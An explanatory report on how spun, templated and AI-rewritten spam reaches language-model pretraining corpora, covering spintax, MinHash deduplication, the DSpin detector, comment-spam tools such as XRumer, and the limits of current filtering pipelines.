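# Spun and Templated Spam in Language Model Training Data, and the Limits of Near-Duplicate Detection

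## What spun and templated spam is, and how it reaches training data

Spinning a text means replacing its words, phrases or sentences with alternatives, by software or by hand, to produce many versions of it. Templated text keeps the same wording in every copy except for a few slots, such as the name of a town or a product. Spammers use both methods to post large numbers of pages and comments that differ superficially but have essentially the same content. They began doing this to get around search engines, but the spam now also reaches language models' training data. Developers start a model's training on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from web pages, and the crawlers that gather those pages also collect spam.

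Many spinning tools read a notation called spintax, in which braces enclose the alternatives and vertical bars separate them:

> {Our|This} guide {explains|shows} how to {pick|choose} a {cheap|low-cost} hotel {by the sea|near the beach}.

On each run the tool picks one entry from every pair of braces. Two possible outputs are:

> Our guide shows how to pick a low-cost hotel by the sea.

> This guide explains how to choose a cheap hotel near the beach.

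Five choices between two options give 2⁵ = 32 versions of this sentence. Ten such sentences would give 2⁵⁰ versions of a short article, more than a quadrillion, although many would share whole sentences.

A template has less room for variety. With the slots in capitals, one might look like this:

> Looking for a reliable SERVICE in CITY? Our CITY team answers calls day and night.

Filling the slots from a list produces:

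> Looking for a reliable plumber in Leeds? Our Leeds team answers calls day and night.

> Looking for a reliable locksmith in Derby? Our Derby team answers calls day and night.

A template that combines fifty services with a thousand towns can produce 50,000 pages. Many legitimate pages, such as software licences and weather forecasts, also come from templates, so using a template does not by itself make a page spam.

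### Why spammers want many distinct copies

Search engines rank a page partly by the links that point to it, so people have a reason to fake links. Google defines link spam as links that people create mainly to manipulate rankings. In a sample forum comment on its policy page, a commenter who signs as Paul gives thanks for the great info, above link text about pizza in San Diego. The comment contains nothing specific to the page where it appears, so it would fit almost any page, and a program can post it on thousands of them.

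Other spam pages are meant to rank in search results themselves. Google's rules describe doorway pages, which target particular cities or regions and funnel visitors to a single destination. A template with a slot for the city name is well suited to producing them.

Identical copies are of little use for either purpose, because when many pages carry the same text, a search engine tends to show one and leave out the rest. Spammers get around this by varying the wording. Google's rules list copying a page and substituting synonyms as an example of abusive scraping. They also list synonym replacement, machine translation and stitching together other sites' content under "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced the scaled-content rule, which applies however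 the pages are made, including with generative AI.

Google ranks pages that break these rules lower or omits them from its results. The pages stay online, so crawlers that gather training data can still copy them.

### Measuring how alike two texts are

An exact duplicate matches another text character for character. Software finds exact duplicates with little computation by reducing each text to a hash, a short fingerprint, and comparing the hashes. Changing one comma normally changes the hash, so even minimal spinning defeats this check.

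A near-duplicate is a document that shares most of its shingles with another. A shingle is a run of *k* consecutive words (or characters) from a document. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles that two documents share divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Take three short advertisements:

- A: our team fixes leaking pipes in Leeds today
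- B: our team fixes leaking pipes in Derby today
- C: our crew fixes dripping pipes in Leeds today

With *k* = 3, A, B and C have six shingles each. The first two in A are "our team fixes" and "team fixes leaking". A and B differ only in the town, as two outputs of a template would. They share four of eight distinct shingles, so their similarity is 4/8 = 0.5. C is a spun version of A with two synonyms swapped. It shares only "pipes in Leeds" and "in Leeds today" with A, two of ten distinct shingles, so their similarity is 2/10 = 0.2.

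For comparison, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of MassiveText, a large corpus, set their threshold for duplicates at 0.8. They also used shingles much longer than three words, so each changed word affects more shingles.

Eight-word texts exaggerate how much one changed word lowers the similarity between templated pages. In a 300-word page with one changed word in the middle, 295 of 301 distinct three-word shingles still match, a similarity of 0.98. This is why Albalak and colleagues describe MinHash, a method that estimates Jaccard similarity from short signatures instead of whole documents, as excellent at finding templated documents. Their examples are licences in which only the names differ and placeholder search-engine text that recurs across websites. A long template with few slots is therefore easy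 to detect. A short template, or one whose slots hold whole sentences, is harder to detect, and spun text is harder still because the substitutions can fall in every sentence.

The Jaccard score of whole documents can miss two kinds of duplicates. A fuzzy duplicate is a passage that matches another except for some replaced, inserted or reordered tokens (the units of text a model reads, often words or pieces of words). A semantic duplicate has the same meaning as another text, whether or not they share any wording. Software finds semantic duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors.

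Spun text is usually a semantic duplicate of its source. Lightly spun text is also a near-duplicate, and even a heavily spun article may contain passages that are fuzzy duplicates of the original. Careless spinning can garble the meaning, so that the copy is no longer a clean semantic duplicate. For example, a tool that treats "great" and "good" as synonyms can turn "Great Britain" into "Good Britain". Templated copies typically share wording more than meaning. Advertisements A and B have almost the same words in the same order, but they offer a plumber in two different towns.

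### From a web page to a training corpus

The usual raw material for training data is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Albalak and colleagues put it at around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes in late 2023, with three to five billion pages added each month. Much of that never reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open language model, gives counts for each stage of the model's data pipeline, which started from 104 crawls between 2013 and the end of 2024.

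| Stage | What happens | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Software strips the page code and keeps the readable text | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | Rules on address, length, symbols and repetition discard pages; a classifier keeps English | 38.7 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Hashing finds identical texts | 12.8 billion |
| MinHash deduplication | Shingle overlap finds near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
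| Substring removal | Software cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | Developers sample more from pages that score well | 3.15 billion |

The filters do most of the removal, but they were not designed for spun text. Length rules alone removed about 40% of the starting pool, and symbol rules another 22%. A blocklist of words in web addresses, the step aimed most directly at spam, removed about 1%. A filter for repetition within a page removed roughly 12.5%, but spinning produces repetition across pages, which a filter that reads one document at a time cannot detect. A spun article of 500 ordinary English words, on a site with no blocklisted words in its address, could pass all of these filters.

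Deduplication by hashing removed 67% of the documents that remained, though repeated crawls of the same site account for part of that. MinHash then removed 23% of the rest. The developers kept the most recent document from each cluster of near-duplicates, so one page remains even when MinHash recognizes a group of spam pages. A quality classifier then scores each page by its resemblance to chosen examples of good text, and low-scoring spam can be dropped even if deduplication never matched it to similar pages. Before this selection, the web pool held about 8 trillion tokens. The final training mix included 4.5 trillion tokens from the web, some of them repeats of high-scoring pages.

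The same basic method was in use in late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes exact hashing, followed by MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts signatures into buckets so that only documents likely to be similar are compared. The next step is a check on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Edit distance would suit lightly spun text, but the check runs only on pairs that MinHash has already proposed, so it can reject false matches but not find pairs that MinHash missed.

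Spam also reaches training data through comments on other people's web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) detected comments on 3.4% of sampled Common Crawl pages. About 72% of test comments survived text extraction. Filtering then kept 7.2% of ordinary comments, and deduplication made no difference.

A crawled page therefore may not reach the training corpus. Website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched for pages from one such maze in FineWeb, a public corpus built on Common Crawl. The two crawls it covered had captured 36 of the maze's pages, but only one appeared among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. A reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline in the same paper kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, which predicts about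 one survivor out of 36. Spun spam that is meant to be readable may well survive at a higher rate than these maze pages.

### What repeated text might do to a model

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model can reach a low loss on a passage because it has learned how such passages generally go, or because it has retained that specific passage, which is called memorization.

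Researchers measure memorization by getting a model to reproduce a text, or by testing whether the model's behaviour reveals that the text was in its training data. Albalak and colleagues cite experiments in which memorization rose with the number of copies, more steeply in larger models. If altered copies have the same effect, a model could strongly memorize a spammer's text from a thousand versions of it, even though each version is technically unique. Otherwise, the harm may be mainly wasted computation.

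Few studies measure spam in pretraining data, so there is little direct evidence about what spun and templated spam gets past the filters, how it affects the models that train on it, or how well cleaning removes it. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a filtered and deduplicated web corpus into 24 page formats, one of which is "Spam / Ads". They wanted every category to have a reasonable presence in the corpus, so some spam evidently remained. But the category also includes short advertisements and pages with no apparent purpose, so its size would not show how much of the text is spun or templated.

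In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb. They found a machine-generated content farm of 1,408,437 documents, 5.32% of the total, that had passed the pipeline's filters. The average MinHash cluster size among its pages was 1.00, so deduplication had found practically no near-copies of them. One would expect this pattern from successful spinning, although Šuppa and colleagues do not show that the pages are spun.

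Most of the evidence on how near-copies affect models comes from whole documents that researchers repeated a known number of times, or from passages that they invented and deliberately altered, rather than from spam. How far these results apply to spam depends on how closely the alterations resemble a spammer's. For instance, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) made fuzzy duplicates by replacing randomly chosen tokens, whereas a spinning tool can change only the words for which it has an alternative.

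## How article-spinning software works and how it was detected

Words missing from a spinning tool's synonym dictionary appear unchanged in every copy. In 2014, three researchers at the University of California, San Diego reverse-engineered a commercial spinner and built a detector based on these unchanged words. They then measured how much spun text spammers had posted on several hundred websites. Spammers have since begun rewriting articles with language models, which don't use a synonym dictionary.

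### From ArticleBot to free paraphrasing tools

Plagiarism Today's *A Brief History of Article Spinning* begins with ArticleBot, a 2004 program that was the first spinner to attract wide attention. Users pasted in an article and the program generated thousands of versions. In mid-2005 the full package cost $100 a month. Competitors drove the price down to a one-time payment of $30 by the time ArticleBot closed in mid-2010. Some later tools also gathered the source texts by copying new posts from blogs. Spammers preferred article directories, sites that host thousands of articles on many subjects, because the authors there were less likely to object.

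According to Plagiarism Today, spinning peaked between mid-2005 and the end of 2010. In February 2011 Google released Panda, a change to its ranking system that affected 12% of search results and lowered the ranking of low-quality content in general. Penguin, an update aimed specifically at spam sites, followed in April 2012. Plagiarism Today says these updates effectively ended spinning as a search tactic, but the San Diego researchers collected most of their data after both updates and still found hundreds of thousands of spun pages.

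Students later also began using spinning tools to get past plagiarism checkers. One teacher received an essay on George Orwell's *1984* in which "Big Brother is watching you" had become "Enormous Sibling is viewing you".

### The Best Spinner

*DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) examined The Best Spinner, a $77-a-year program that users of search-spam forums treated as the standard tool. Spammers started with campaign software such as SEnuke or XRumer, which helped them pick a source article, often one unrelated to the site they wanted to promote. The Best Spinner then produced versions of the article and could submit them to CopyScape, a plagiarism checker, to confirm that they passed. The campaign software posted the versions on hundreds of sites, with links to the promoted site, through proxies that hid where the posts came from. One seller offered to spin and post 500 articles for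 $5, while people who spun text by hand charged up to $8 an hour.

When a user loads an article, The Best Spinner turns it into spintax and then picks from the alternatives. The main settings are:

- **Frequency:** the program tries to replace every word, or one word in two, three or four.
- **Maximum synonyms:** this limits the number of alternatives for each word.
- **Remove original:** the program drops the original word from the alternatives, so a word selected for spinning always changes.
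- **Auto-select inside spun text:** the program spins the alternatives themselves, which produces nested spintax.

The manual advised changing at least one word in four. It said that checkers such as CopyScape compare runs of four or more words, since shorter runs produce too many false matches. If every fourth word changes, every run of four words contains a changed word, so none matches the source. In practice some runs still match, because the program cannot always find a replacement for the fourth word and may pick the original again unless the user removes it from the options.

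The program downloads the latest dictionary each time it starts and stores it in encrypted form. Zhang and colleagues decompiled the program, imitated its login to get the key, and decrypted the file. In August 2013 the dictionary held 750,114 synonyms on 92,386 lines, or about eight per line. Each line starts with a word or phrase to replace, and does not necessarily include the synonyms of its synonyms. For example, the line for "house" might include "residence", and the line for "residence" might include "dwelling", even if "dwelling" is not on the line for "house". Two spun versions of one sentence can therefore contain words that the dictionary never pairs directly.

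### Testing four ways to match spun copies

Zhang and colleagues took a 482-word article about mobile advertising from a directory and spun five copies under each of 16 combinations of settings. They used five unrelated articles as controls. With at most three synonyms per word, an average of 84% of a copy's words still matched the original when the program was set to replace every fourth word, and 49% matched when it was set to replace every word. Under the harshest settings, 35% matched.

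They then compared the articles in four ways, each time computing a Jaccard similarity. The ranges below cover all 16 combinations.

| What the method compares | Spun copies | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of four words (shingles) | 21.1–60.7% | 20.1% |
| The sequence of parts of speech in each sentence | 20.8–38.8% | 20.1% |
| Words absent from the synonym dictionary | 74.9–97.7% | 27.8% |
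| Words in the dictionary, counting synonyms as matches | 77.0–93.0% | 59.4% |

Shingles were poor at matching spun copies of the same article. At the harshest settings, these copies scored barely more similar than articles on different subjects. Even the highest similarity score, 60.7%, is well below MassiveText's 80% threshold for duplicates.

Comparing sentences by their parts of speech did no better. This method depends on synonyms preserving a sentence's grammatical pattern, but The Best Spinner often replaces a word with a different part of speech, or a phrase with a single word.

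The 20.1% for unrelated articles is odd, because unrelated articles normally share very few four-word runs. The averages may include each article's perfect match with itself, which would add 20 percentage points in a group of five. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this, but none of their scores for shingles or parts of speech is below 20%. If the averages do include these self-matches, different spun copies shared only about 1% to 51% of their shingles. The ranking of the methods would not change, and the gap between spun and unrelated articles on the dictionary test would be even wider.

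### The immutable method

Zhang and colleagues call the words outside the dictionary "immutables" and the words and phrases in it "mutables". Their detector, DSpin, works as follows:

1. It strips a page down to its text and ignores links, which spammers vary from copy to copy.
2. It reads the text from the beginning and looks up each word. If the dictionary lacks the word, DSpin tries the phrases that the word forms with up to five of the words after it. Whatever it finds is a mutable, and the rest are immutables.
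3. It numbers repeated immutables, so that a name that occurs three times counts as three items.
4. For two pages, it computes the Jaccard similarity of their immutables. A score of 75% or more makes the pair a candidate.
5. It checks each candidate pair again using the mutables.

If the dictionary contained every word in the plumbing advertisements except "our", "in" and the names of towns, those would be the immutables. Advertisement A, "our team fixes leaking pipes in Leeds today", and its spun version C, "our crew fixes dripping pipes in Leeds today", would then have the same three immutables, so their similarity would be 1, compared with 0.2 for three-word shingles.

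The method is less well suited to templated text. Advertisement B has the same wording as A but names Derby, so the two share only "our" and "in", two of four immutables. A template's slots tend to hold names, which synonym dictionaries leave out. A long template would still score well, because its fixed wording would contain many more immutables.

Real spun copies do not reach a perfect score because DSpin can mislabel replaceable words as fixed. It may find the first word of a phrase in the dictionary, mark only that word as replaceable and treat the rest as fixed, although the spinner can replace the whole phrase. The 75% threshold comes from the controlled test, in which the lowest score for spun copies was 74.9%.

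Immutables made up only 6% of an average page, so comparing them takes little computation, but a few symbols or foreign words can make unrelated pages look alike. DSpin therefore ignores pages with fewer than two immutables and runs a second check on the other words, the mutables. It counts the mutables that both pages contain, then pairs up leftover words that are synonyms, then leftover words that are synonyms of synonyms. The last step handles synonym lists that do not chain. The matches must make up at least 70% of the mutables found in either page. This check would be a poor detector alone, since unrelated articles scored 59.4% on it. It also takes much more computation, so DSpin runs it only on pairs that have already passed the first test.

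For each immutable, DSpin lists the pages that contain it, then counts how many lists each pair of pages shares. This avoids comparing every page with every other, which would take too long on a large crawl. DSpin then links matching pages into clusters. If page 1 matches page 2 and page 2 matches page 3, all three go into one cluster, which should correspond to one source article.

To test DSpin, Zhang and colleagues spun 30 articles 20 times each, at the recommended rate of one word in three. DSpin found all 600 copies and matched them to their sources. But this was the easiest possible case, because DSpin had the same dictionary as the spinner.

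On the open web, a spammer may have used an older dictionary or a different tool. An older dictionary seems to matter little, as 94% of The Best Spinner's dictionary was unchanged after 138 days. The effect of a different tool is harder to judge. In *DSPIN*, the slides for their conference talk, Zhang, Wang and Voelker point out that they found spun articles on the web without knowing which tools had produced them. That is some evidence that DSpin works on other tools' output, but it doesn't show how many of those pages DSpin missed. The researchers did not test other spinners or text spun by hand.

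Relying on a dictionary is also a practical weakness. A vendor could keep the dictionary on its own servers and spin articles there, so nobody could copy it. Zhang and colleagues answer that a researcher could submit articles to such a service many times and note which words never change. That would work, but someone would have to repeat the process for each tool and language.

### How much spun text the researchers found

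Zhang and colleagues bought a package of more than 15,000 links from a seller on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to find sites that spammers used. The seller's report led them to 797 wikis with permissions loose enough for spammers to post. They crawled recent changes to these wikis throughout December 2012 and analysed one crawl per day. For comparison, they collected articles published between January 2012 and May 2013 on GoArticles, a large article directory.

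DSpin first discarded pages that had no visible text or article body, had fewer than 50 words, were crowded with links, or were not in English.

| Pages | Abused wikis | GoArticles |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,233,595 | 1,239,700 |
| After the filters and removal of exact duplicates | 427,881 | 1,003,317 |
| Flagged by their immutables | 244,107 | 100,181 |
| Spun, after the second check and removal of near-duplicates | 225,070 | 71,876 |

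On the wikis, 632,966 pages passed the filters. Of these, 205,085 (32.4%) were exact duplicates and 225,070 (35.6%) were spun. The paper also gives the spun share as 52%, which is its share of the 427,881 pages left after removing exact duplicates. The GoArticles figure of about 7% also excludes exact duplicates, so 52% is the right figure to compare it with.

None of these figures is an estimate for the web as a whole. Zhang and colleagues picked the wikis because spammers were posting there. GoArticles is a milder case, since article directories generally forbid spun content. But spammers targeted it too, because search engines counted its links.

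The count of spun pages also includes some that were barely spun. Zhang and colleagues drew 99 clusters from each site collection and inspected two pages from each cluster. They found no unrelated pairs, but 27 of the wiki pairs and 14 of the GoArticles pairs were mostly duplicates that differed in a title or footer. Ordinary near-duplicate detection might have caught those. The study does not estimate how many spun pages DSpin missed. Some of the articles it found read smoothly, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a person worked on them.

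Most campaigns were small. On the wikis, 80% of clusters had nine pages or fewer, though one campaign placed 716 pages on 228 domains. The average cluster covered 12 domains, so software that checks for duplicates one site at a time would miss many matches. Nearly three quarters of the wiki campaigns with usable dates lasted less than a day.

The source article may also be online. Zhang and colleagues found 229 clusters with pages from both the wikis and GoArticles, usually a single GoArticles page and many wiki pages. Most of the wiki pages appeared weeks or months after the GoArticles page, which suggests that spammers were taking articles from the directory to spin. A crawler that covers both kinds of site can therefore collect the original along with its copies.

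### Detection by writing style

A detector that worked from the text alone would not need the dictionary. In *Accurate Detection of Automatically Spun Content via Stylometric Analysis*, Shahid, Farooqi and colleagues (2017) looked for traces that spinning leaves in a text's style. Stylometry measures style through features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of common words, and is usually used to identify authors. They generated a corpus with a popular spinner and reported that their method could recognize spun documents and identify the source of each. Because the documents came from known software, the result does not show how well the method would work on a mixed crawl.

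Some of the traces are obvious to a human reader. *Tortured phrases* (2021), a study of strange wording in scientific papers, reports that Spinbot, a free tool that replaces words with synonyms, turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", "man-made brainpower" or "computerized reasoning" on different runs. Similar wording appeared on the MSN website, which ran an obituary of a former basketball player under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage* used the case to warn about digital plagiarism mills.

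Software can learn to recognize such substitutions from examples. *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021) compared trained classifiers with commercial plagiarism checkers on the output of two spinners. One spinner, SpinnerChief, replaced an average of 12.58% of words at one setting and 19.37% at another. The checkers search for identical text, so they did worse as more words changed. The classifiers recognized most of the characteristic replacements. However, they only label a text as spun or not spun, and deduplication would also require finding its other copies.

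Style features work less well on more careful rewriting. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, studied programs that alter a text's style to disguise who wrote it. They tried a detector based on style features, similar to the one for spun text, and new detectors that measured "smoothness" by using a language model to estimate how probable each word is in its context. Human writing tends to contain more high-probability words, while a clumsy synonym gets a low probability.

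Mahmood and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really were altered) with recall (the share of altered texts that the detector flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On four data sets of short essays and blog posts, the style detector scored between 0.49 and 0.71, while the best smoothness detectors scored between 0.77 and 0.95. The comparison somewhat favors the smoothness detectors, because Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 designs and reported the best for each data set.

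The error rate also depended heavily on the disguising program. In one comparison, it averaged 0.07 for a program that simplified sentences and substituted synonyms, and 0.72 for one that used word embeddings to help choose replacements. Better word choice had therefore weakened the smoothness cue before spammers had capable chatbots. The texts in this comparison were not spam, but a spinner that chose synonyms as carefully would presumably be just as hard to detect.

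### Rewriting by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole article from a one-line instruction. Brewster, Wang and Palmer (2023) identified 37 websites that used chatbots to rewrite articles from CNN, Reuters, *The New York Times* and other news outlets without credit. Their investigation, *Plagiarism-Bot?*, was for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Every one of the 37 sites had published at least one leftover error message, such as a chatbot's statement that it could not rewrite a title. They could find only sites whose operators had missed these messages, and they thought hundreds or thousands of other sites might be doing the same.

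They also ran 43 of the rewritten articles through Grammarly's plagiarism checker, which failed to find the source of 34 and rated ten of those as free of plagiarism. The checker searches for matching text, so this result is consistent with the earlier tests on spun text.

The whole process soon became easy to automate. In June 2024 a journalist at the technology news outlet 404 Media paid $365.63 for a site that rewrote other people's reporting with ChatGPT. The site published 53 articles in one day, in what the journalist called "perfect English". The new owners of TUAW, a defunct technology blog, instead ran the blog's old articles through a summarization tool and published the results under the names of its former writers, according to 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog*.

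NewsGuard (2026) listed 3,006 "AI content farms" in March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. A site qualifies if an AI detector attributes a substantial part of its content to AI, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. Jordaan (2026) reported a count of more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. The gap suggests that the totals depend heavily on who is looking and what they count. NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

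Neither count separates rewritten articles from those fabricated by a model. One of NewsGuard's examples, from October 2025, is a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor, and there may have been no source article to copy.

Brown Brothers Media buys established news sites and fills them with AI-generated articles. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) counted many thousands of these articles a month and described plagiarism and fake writers across the network. The company had claimed in 2025 that its sites drew more than 50 million page views a month. It began deleting large amounts of content when the reporters asked questions, and by the end of September 2026 it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily (Harrison Dupré and Christian, *That Company That Buys Struggling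 News Sites*, 2026). Deleting pages does not remove them from crawls already archived. Corpus developers' blocklists of spam addresses are also unlikely to include established news sites.

Rewriting by a language model removes most of the cues that worked on spun text:

- **Fixed words.** A model has no synonym dictionary, so a detector cannot look up which words will survive. Names, figures and quotations often do, because the story depends on them, but two journalists who cover the same event independently will share many of those too.
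- **Synonym pairs.** DSpin's second check ignores word order, so moving sentences around would not defeat it. But a model can also condense a passage, add to it, or reword it in ways that no dictionary lists.
- **Odd wording.** A capable model leaves "artificial intelligence" as it is, because it chooses words that suit the context.
- **Low smoothness.** Models favour words that are probable in context, so a rewritten article can be smoother than its source. A detector that looks for rough text would then let it through.

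AI detectors, such as the one from Pangram Labs that NewsGuard uses, instead try to recognize text that a model has written. They can help identify a content farm, but they do not show which article a page came from or which other pages share that source. Mahmood and colleagues also cite experiments in which detectors became less accurate when a different model had written the text.

Spinning still leaves some traces. One rewritten *New York Times* article kept phrases such as "passion for music" from the original, and retained passages like this would be fuzzy duplicates if they were long enough. Error messages are easy to search for, but an operator can easily delete them. Publishing dozens of articles a day is also suspicious, but software that compares only the text of pages can't detect it.

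The two kinds of spam may also differ in how many copies they produce. Spinners are designed to make many versions of one article, whereas in most documented cases of rewriting by language models, a site made one version of each article it took. Several sites may well rewrite the same popular story, but none of these investigations counted how many versions of each article were online.

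## Comment spam and templated pages observed in the field

A spam comment adds a few sentences to someone else's page, whereas a spun article takes up a whole page. Spammers usually post comments to place a link, so the text only has to look harmless enough for the site's owner to leave it up. They use software that fills in a template, and in 2013 one spammer posted the template itself by mistake. Researchers have also searched large collections of web pages or emails for text that spammers reused.

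### How spammers post comments in bulk

Bulk posting was already a commercial service in 2002. In *Bulletin board spam*, Willison (2002) described a company that offered to submit messages to more than 120,000 web-based bulletin boards, many of them simple forums that let anyone post without logging in. The Register (2007) reported on XRumer, a program that could also get past registration checks. It cost around $450, and its creator said it could post over 1,100 comments in less than 15 minutes.

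Shin, Gupta and Myers (2011), in *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator*, took XRumer apart. They ran the demo version against a forum of their own, because testing the full version properly would have meant spamming other people's sites. For the remaining features they relied on the program's documentation, and they did not try to measure how well it works in practice. A campaign goes roughly like this:

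1. **Finding targets.** A companion program called Hrefer sends keywords to search engines and collects forums from the results. Keywords close to the spammer's subject help, since a forum is less likely to filter out a post that fits in.
2. **Registering.** XRumer fills in the sign-up form and completes the email confirmation. It solves simple CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out, and can send harder ones to paid services that charged about $1 per thousand.
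3. **Choosing where to post.** The program looks for topics that the spammer has listed, then for general sections such as "Off topic", and failing that picks the most visited topic.
4. **Composing the message.** It picks one option from each slot of a template and includes the link.
5. **Checking the result.** It reads the page that the forum returns and records whether the post went through.

XRumer's templates use the same braces and bars as article spintax, with some extra commands. One inserts the host site's name, another adds deliberate typos, and a third changes the text according to the site's top-level domain, so a comment can open with "Hi!" on a .com site and "Bonjour!" on a .fr site. Users had to supply their own synonyms, although the rival program SEnuke offered an automatic thesaurus. XRumer can also post a question from one account and the advertisement from another, so that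 the spam looks like a requested answer.

Comment spam affects more than abandoned sites. In *A Quantitative Study of Forum Spamming Using Context-based Analysis*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found spammed forums among the top 20 search results. XRumer is also still around. In *BotmasterLabs* (2026), Vastel, Sama and colleagues investigated the company behind it for the security firm Castle.

### A template posted by mistake

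In April 2013 the programmer Scott Hanselman was getting spam comments that his filter, Akismet, kept missing, although it had caught about 99% of spam for years. He then received a very long comment in which a spammer had apparently posted the entire source template, with all the alternatives still in it (Hanselman 2013, *Exposed*).

One of the shortest recipes, which The Week reprinted in *11 spam comments that look like drunk thesauruses*, begins with "I" and a choice of "want to", "wish to" or "desire to". It continues:

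> {read|learn} {more|even more}{things|issues} {approximately|about} it!

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible comments. A longer recipe appears in Language Log's *Anatomy of a spambot*. The commenter says that someone in a social media group shared the site, promises to bookmark it, and praises the blog and its design. It has nine slots:

| Slot | Options |
|---|---|
| Greeting, such as "Howdy" or "Hi there" | 6 |
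| "Myspace" or "Facebook" | 2 |
| "site" or "website" | 2 |
| Having a look, such as "check it out" | 4 |
| "enjoying" or "loving" | 2 |
| "book-marking" or "bookmarking" | 2 |
| Adjective for the blog | 8 |
| Adjective for its design | 9 |
| "style and design", "design and style" or "design" | 3 |

The number of possible comments is therefore:

6 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 9 × 3 = 82,944

If the program picks every option with equal probability, an exact repeat among the 82,944 versions becomes more likely than not after about 340 comments, or five minutes' work at the speed XRumer's creator advertised. The wording between the slots never changes, so every version contains "and will be tweeting this to my followers". This repetition lets a person check a suspicious comment by searching for its text. One of Hanselman's readers received a comment that Akismet had missed, searched Google for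 its opening lines, and got Hanselman's post as the first result.

Another blogger received a template in the same way and quoted it in *Anatomy of a Spam Comment*. The quoted passage has eight slots and 960 possible outputs. Even the fixed text is garbled, with phrases like "in accession capital to assert", so the spammer probably made the template from a comment that was already spun.

Repeated spinning would also explain some of the odder comments people have collected. The Week traces "shield this hike" back to "keep this up", with "keep" becoming "protect" and then "shield", and "up" becoming "increase" and then "hike". A 2011 blog post, *Your writing style has been surprised me*, reproduces a series of finished comments, including one whose author expects to "be told many new stuff right right here". Each round of spinning can change words that the previous round left alone, so two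 comments spun from the same original may share little wording.

### Why document-level methods overlook comments

Most steps in a pretraining pipeline keep or drop a whole document. A comment from the nine-slot recipe has about 40 words, so below a 1,000-word article it makes up about 4% of the text. The article largely determines the page's quality score, and it also determines which other pages count as near-duplicates, because the same spam under two different articles does not make the pages similar. If the article is good, the page stays in the corpus, along with any comment that survived text extraction. This fits the experiment by Graf and colleagues, in which deduplication did not change how many test comments survived.

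Substring removal works within documents, but the Olmo 3 pipeline only cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. The nine-slot comment is about 240 characters long, so even a verbatim copy would normally be too short to remove unless the text next to it was also the same. Developers could remove comment sections during text extraction, but they would also lose the genuine discussion.

A filter that examines comments individually can compare each comment's vocabulary with that of the post above it and the page it links to. An advertisement for handbags should stand out under an article on physics. Generic praise is harder to judge this way because it contains few words about any subject. Spammers can also copy text from the post. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online attacks, described comment spam that consisted of excerpts from the article it was posted under. Such a comment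 matches the article's vocabulary and is likely to pass a quality filter if the article does.

Filters can also group comments by the site they promote and measure how well each group compresses. Repetitive text compresses more than varied text, so a group of comments from one template should stand out even if each comment looks normal by itself. But this method needs the link addresses, which a pipeline that keeps only a page's readable text has usually removed before deduplication.

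### Pages stitched together from existing sentences

Spammers can also build whole pages from reused fragments. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork found a large example by accident while crawling 151 million pages weekly for 11 weeks. They noticed that German pages were about nine times as likely as others to change completely between visits. The cause was an operator with more than a million URLs across 116,654 host names, all on one server. For each request, the server assembled a new page from grammatical German sentences in random order.

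The researchers noticed the operator's pages only because the text changed between visits. They therefore developed a method that needs only one crawl, described in *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005). They applied it to the 151 million pages from late 2002 and to another 96 million from 2004.

They first removed near-duplicates, keeping one page from each group. Their test had less than a 5% chance of matching two pages that shared under 82.5% of their phrases. From each remaining page, they used 84 hash functions to sample 84 phrases, each a run of five words. They called a phrase popular if it appeared in the samples of at least five pages. On most of the German operator's pages, between 50 and 80 of the 84 sampled phrases were popular.

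The stitched pages stood out even after near-duplicate removal. To see how this can happen, suppose a spammer has 1,000 sentences and puts 20 of them, chosen at random, on each of a million pages. Two of these pages share 0.4 sentences on average, so comparing pages in pairs finds almost nothing. But each sentence appears on about 20,000 pages, so software that counts phrases across the whole collection easily detects the repetition.

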